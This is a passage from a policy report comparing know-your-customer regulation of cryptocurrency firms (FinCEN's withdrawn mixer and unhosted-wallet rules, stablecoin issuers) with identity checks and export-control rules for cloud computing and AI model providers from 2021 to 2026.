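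FinCEN justified the proposal by citing the use of mixers by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and North Korea. It believed that the illicit share of mixing was growing. But it conceded, as DLA Piper (2023) noted, that it had too little information about the transactions to fully assess how much mixing was legitimate. FinCEN could use this lack of information as a reason to collect reports, while opponents could use it to argue that FinCEN had not shown that a whole class of transactions was dangerous.

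The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, objected that mixing has legitimate uses and that the rule would push business abroad. A person paid in cryptocurrency, for instance, may not want their employer to see how they spend it. The proposed definition of mixing was also broad enough that it could cover splitting up a payment or using an address only once, which many users do for privacy without using a mixer.

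FinCEN withdrew the proposal on October 5, 2026. It said it had considered the comments and was acting under the administration's "deregulatory agenda", as part of an effort to make cryptocurrency rules "fit-for-purpose". FinCEN did not dispute the earlier findings about North Korea or terrorist groups in its announcement. Under the ordinary rules, exchanges must still report mixing that looks suspicious, but they do not have to report a transaction only because it involves mixing.

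### The withdrawn rule on unhosted wallets

On the same day, FinCEN withdrew its December 2020 proposal on unhosted wallets. The proposal applied to banks and money services businesses when their customers exchanged coins with such a wallet, or with one hosted in certain foreign countries. According to CryptoSlate's *FinCEN CVC/LTDA Transaction Reporting NPRM*, firms would have had to keep records and verify customers' identities for transactions above $3,000, and report those above $10,000. They would also have had to collect the other party's name and physical address.

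The Treasury argued that the existing rules had a gap. A bank must report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but an exchange had to report an equivalent transfer of coins to a private wallet only if it looked suspicious. Cash is bulky, but someone can send millions of dollars in cryptocurrency abroad within minutes. Terrorists, ransomware gangs and sanctioned countries could take advantage of this, and the exchange was the last place where the authorities could easily attach a name to the coins.

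Opponents objected on privacy grounds that a report on cryptocurrency reveals more than a report on cash. A cash report covers one withdrawal, but once the government knows who owns a blockchain address, it can look up every other payment to or from it. If the reports leaked, anyone could look up the same payments.

Critics also raised practical objections. Exchanges could not reliably check what customers told them about recipients, and some transfers go to a program, which has no name or physical address. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, called the requirements "technically impossible in most cases". It also claimed that wallet owners would have had to collect and report information, and that the rule would ultimately have banned direct transfers between individuals. Both claims overstate the proposal, which put the duties on banks and money services businesses and did not cover payments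 between two private wallets. Because of that exclusion, no information would have been collected when the first private wallet to receive funds later sent them to another.

The Treasury published the proposal in the last weeks of the first Trump administration and at first allowed only 15 days for comments, over the Christmas holidays. It received thousands of comments, and the Biden administration extended the deadline but never finished the rule. In August 2024 the Treasury's regulatory agenda listed the proposal as withdrawn. CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) treated this as the official end of a proposal that had arguably been dead for years. FinCEN issued its formal notice of withdrawal two years later, during the second Trump administration.

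### How much illicit money still reaches exchanges

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much criminal money passes through regulated exchanges. Analysts can trace coins from addresses they have linked to crime, but they miss crimes they don't know about. Most published totals also combine well-regulated exchanges with lax ones.

Chainalysis, which traces blockchain payments, publishes the most widely cited estimates. It estimated that known criminal addresses sent $22.2 billion to exchanges and other services in 2023, down from $31.5 billion in 2022, with centralized exchanges the main destination. For 2025 it estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion, less than 1% of the volume it tracked. Much of the increase in these receipts came from sanctioned entities. The 2025 figure measures money arriving at illicit addresses, so it is a poor guide to how much later reached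 an exchange.

Chainalysis sells its software to exchanges and governments, so it benefits when they think crime is a serious problem and tracing can help. It also helped build the government's case against Storm. Court documents show that the company earned fees in 2022 as a Tornado Cash relayer, a service that helps users withdraw money without revealing their addresses.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, a nonprofit news organization that does not sell tracing tools, found that at least $408 million moved from Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, to Binance accounts between July 2024 and July 2025. FinCEN has identified Huione as a major money laundering concern. Binance was subject to the 2023 settlement when the transfers took place. The transfers suggest that large sums from high-risk sources can still reach an exchange under close supervision,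 though they do not prove that every payment was criminal.

### Stablecoin issuers

While FinCEN was dropping its proposals, Congress extended the BSA to another kind of cryptocurrency business. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes licensed issuers of payment stablecoins financial institutions under the BSA. Payment stablecoins are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Their issuers must run anti-money-laundering programs, identify customers and report suspicious activity. The Act gives these duties a firmer legal basis than exchanges' duties, which rest on FinCEN's reading of its 2011 definition.

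A stablecoin issuer can usually freeze its coins in any wallet, including an unhosted one, whereas an exchange loses control of coins when a customer withdraws them. The Act requires issuers to be technically able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order, but it does not require them to identify everyone who holds their coins. Most people get stablecoins from an exchange or another person, so they never become the issuer's customers.

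Regulators have been slower than Congress intended when it gave them until July 2026 to issue the Act's regulations. On April 8, 2026, FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules on anti-money-laundering programs and sanctions, according to the law firm Sidley. *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, includes under July a separate proposal on identifying customers. The Act takes effect by January 18, 2027, even if the agencies have not finished.

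## Identity checks for cloud computing and AI models, 2021 to 2026

While FinCEN was deciding what duties to impose on cryptocurrency firms, the Commerce Department was trying to create similar ones for cloud companies. It had less to build on, because companies that rented out computing power had no general duty to identify their customers. Providers told the department in 2021 that they had no standard set of questions for new customers, though they normally asked for an e-mail address and a payment method.

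### The 2021 order on foreign customers

On January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing power in someone else's data center. The order was about hacking and did not mention AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. Many rented through foreign resellers, which made them harder to trace.

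Providers would have to record a foreign customer's name, address, national identification number, e-mail address and telephone number. They would also have to record how the customer paid, including any cryptocurrency wallet address, and the IP address, date and time of each visit to the account. This is more than a bank must collect to open an account. The order covered purchases of any size and free trials. It also let Commerce restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in particular countries, if they were a source of cyberattacks. FinCEN used a similar power, to impose special measures, for its mixer proposal.

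The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. Commerce took three years.

### Egan and Heim's threshold for AI training

In the meantime, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks for the few cloud customers, American or foreign, who used enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They suggested starting the threshold at the amount used for models like GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can track a customer's total without looking at its code or data. They would complete the checks before the customer crossed the threshold.

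A customer above the threshold would have to show proof of incorporation and name its directors and beneficial owners (anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it). It would also describe in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. The provider would then watch for use that did not match this description, such as signs that a customer was training a model after saying it would only run a finished one.

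Providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might cover customers that are on a sanctions list, have unexplained funding, have strong ties to a country of concern, or ask for much more computing power than the leading models needed. A bank filing a suspicious activity report has to rely more on its own judgment about what looks wrong.

Egan and Heim took most of these duties from banking rules, and also noted problems those rules had run into. Banks largely ignored the BSA's reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by splitting up their cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a large project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but noted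 that antitrust law might hinder such sharing. Complying with financial crime rules also cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost much less because it would affect so few customers.

The customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to check. Training a model and running one can both use thousands of chips, and some cloud services use encryption designed to keep even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at how the customer wanted its chips connected, which tends to differ between training and running a model.

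*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. It argued that they could secure AI systems, keep records for the government, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. Banks already perform four similar functions.

### The 2024 proposal

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to add AI training to the rules it was already supposed to be writing. In response, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify every foreign customer's identity and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

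Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for such a model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explained that a provider would have to report if it knew of such a transaction or was aware of a high probability of one. A provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

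The identity checks were therefore much broader than Egan and Heim's in that they would have covered a foreigner renting a single small server, but narrower in that they would not have covered an American company training the largest model in the world. In practice, a provider would still have had to ask its American customers for at least enough information to establish that they were American.

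The objections resembled those to FinCEN's proposals on mixers and unhosted wallets. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a note from the law firm Fenwick by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, pointed out that the definition of IaaS was wide enough to include content delivery networks and services that look up domain names. The i2Coalition (2024), an internet industry group, had "grave concerns" about the effect on companies and on users' privacy, and thought the rule would harm national security. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF shared the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective. Some commenters had already said in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and others had said that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

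Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished. No final rule appears to have followed.

### The November 2026 rule

Commerce ended up regulating cloud computing through its controls on chips. The United States already required a license to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. Commerce had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

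In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would fill a perceived gap in the department's authority. Commerce issued its own rule in November. The rule regulates the chip based on what its seller or owner knows about how a data center will use it, so Commerce did not have to call rental an export.

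The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, must get a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department reviews applications case by case. A data center that was already supplying such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

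The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Despite the Treasury's role, the rule has little in common with the BSA.

#### What the threshold means in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes speeds at different lengths comparable.

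Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

- One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With 16-bit numbers the H100 is half as fast, but its TPP is the same. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes only about 333 of them to reach the threshold.

This is a low threshold by the standards of the earlier proposals. If 758 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would do about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a tenth of the amount in Biden's order. The new threshold is also based on the computing power a customer has at one time, whereas Egan and Heim would have counted the total used. A Chinese company could stay below it by renting fewer chips, such as 700 H100s, for longer.

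Renting 700 H100s at each of two sites may not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Split rentals would be harder to catch at two unconnected data centers with different owners, because neither owner would necessarily know about the other rental. But it is also harder to train one model on unconnected chips.

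#### What a data center must find out

Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data center in Malaysia. That is 15.8 million TPP, so the data center's operator must find out where the customer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it. If the Singapore company belongs to a holding company in Dubai, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen, the operator needs a license. The Bureau expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control.

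The data center must keep monitoring how its chips are used after it buys them. If it starts with European customers and later gives a Chinese customer more than the threshold, it needs a license for the change of use. To rely on the exemption for recommendation systems, it must also know what the customer is doing, which again raises Egan and Heim's problem of verifying a customer's purpose.

Unlike the rules for money transmitters, this rule does not require a data center to register, appoint a compliance officer, train its staff or arrange an independent review. The data center also does not have to verify every customer's identity or file suspicious activity reports. The rule has no equivalent of the Travel Rule, so a reseller does not automatically pass its customers' names to the data center, although the rule does cover indirect access. But a data center needs government permission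 to serve a large Chinese customer, whereas an exchange can usually accept a risky customer without asking first.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Its one reporting requirement applies to companies with American headquarters, which are exempt from the license if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports cover chip shipments and do not replace reports on suspicious customers.

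The rule also seems to leave out data centers in the United States, because a chip that an American company buys and runs in Virginia has not been exported, no matter who rents it. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered the customer renting that chip.

### Checks by AI companies

Customers of a model API send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. No US law appears to require the owner to verify customers' identities, though sanctions law forbids serving certain people. The 2021 order defines IaaS as a service on which customers can run software they choose, which a model API normally does not let them do. Commerce has also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed export controls on the parameters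 of some advanced models, but the government never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it.

The companies have introduced their own checks. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Someone from the organization submits a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI explained that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. In February 2026 it added identity checks for people who wanted fuller access to its models for cybersecurity work, where the same request may come from a defender or an attacker.

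Anthropic's main restriction, in place since September 2025, is that it refuses to serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. It was concerned that such companies could be forced to share data with their governments and were using foreign subsidiaries to get access to its products. The rule is close to the ultimate-parent test that Commerce adopted a year later, but it has no minimum amount of computing. In 2026 Anthropic also started asking some individual users for a photo ID.

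Customers have evaded these controls on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use to train their own. Some of the access came through resellers, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests, much as a cryptocurrency mixer pools coins. Anthropic found the accounts largely from patterns in their use.

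In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to get into its AI service and had resold the access to people making harmful images. Better identity checks would not have helped much, because the customers whose credentials were stolen had given their real identities.

### Comparing cryptocurrency with cloud computing and AI

Egan and Heim compare cloud companies with banks but do not discuss cryptocurrency exchanges. Most of the cryptocurrency parallels below are inferences from how the rules and technologies work.

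| Cryptocurrency | AI | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Cloud provider | Egan and Heim's comparison with banks, extended to exchanges |
| Exchange | Model API provider | Inference |
| Offshore exchange | Foreign data center | Inference |
| Unhosted wallet | Privately owned chips | Inference, using Egan and Heim's point that sellers cannot take chips back |
| Unhosted wallet or mixing software | Open-weight model | Inference, in line with FATF's warning about such models |

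The case for regulating cloud providers is in some ways stronger than it was for exchanges. Egan and Heim name five large companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that have the money and staff to check customers properly. New competitors are also harder to start, since a rival to Amazon's cloud business needs land, electricity and many chips, while Binance became one of the world's largest exchanges within a few years using little more than software. However, this argument depends on a high computing threshold. At roughly $30,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $23 million, which many smaller companies can afford.

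The United States also has some leverage over foreign data centers because it can cut off their supply of new chips if they break the rules. It could do little to BTC-e until Vinnik traveled to Greece. Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which is more than FATF can do to a country with a lax exchange. Foreign data centers can still disguise who their customers are, and they have a reason to if those customers pay well. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. Critics of the 2024 proposal worried that foreign customers would stop using American technology. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access partly for that reason. They wanted the government to learn who was using the chips before deciding whom to restrict, whereas the 2026 rule starts with the restriction.

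Investigators have less evidence when a cloud provider fails to check its customers' identities than when a cryptocurrency exchange does. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so a tracing company can find suspicious payments to an exchange without the exchange's help. Computing has no such ledger. The provider's own records may be the only evidence of who rented its chips, and a dishonest provider can falsify them.

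Identity checks are also less informative for AI than for finance. A customer's name is enough to enforce a sanctions list or a rule on Chinese ownership, but it is little help in predicting whether a properly registered biotechnology company will use a model to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Banks have a similar difficulty, but they can ask where money came from, and the crime has often already happened. A cloud provider would have to guess what a customer will do later, usually without seeing its data. API providers can judge better because they can read the requests, though this reduces their customers' privacy.

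Cloud and API providers can check only the people who use their services. A cloud provider can switch off the chips it rents out, but nobody can switch off chips that a company owns, just as an exchange cannot recover coins from a customer's private wallet. Chips are expensive and hard to move in large numbers, and their sellers can ask where they are going, whereas an open-weight model can be copied for almost nothing. FinCEN's abandoned wallet rule would have required exchanges to collect a name when coins left the exchange, but a developer that has published its model may never deal with the people who use it.
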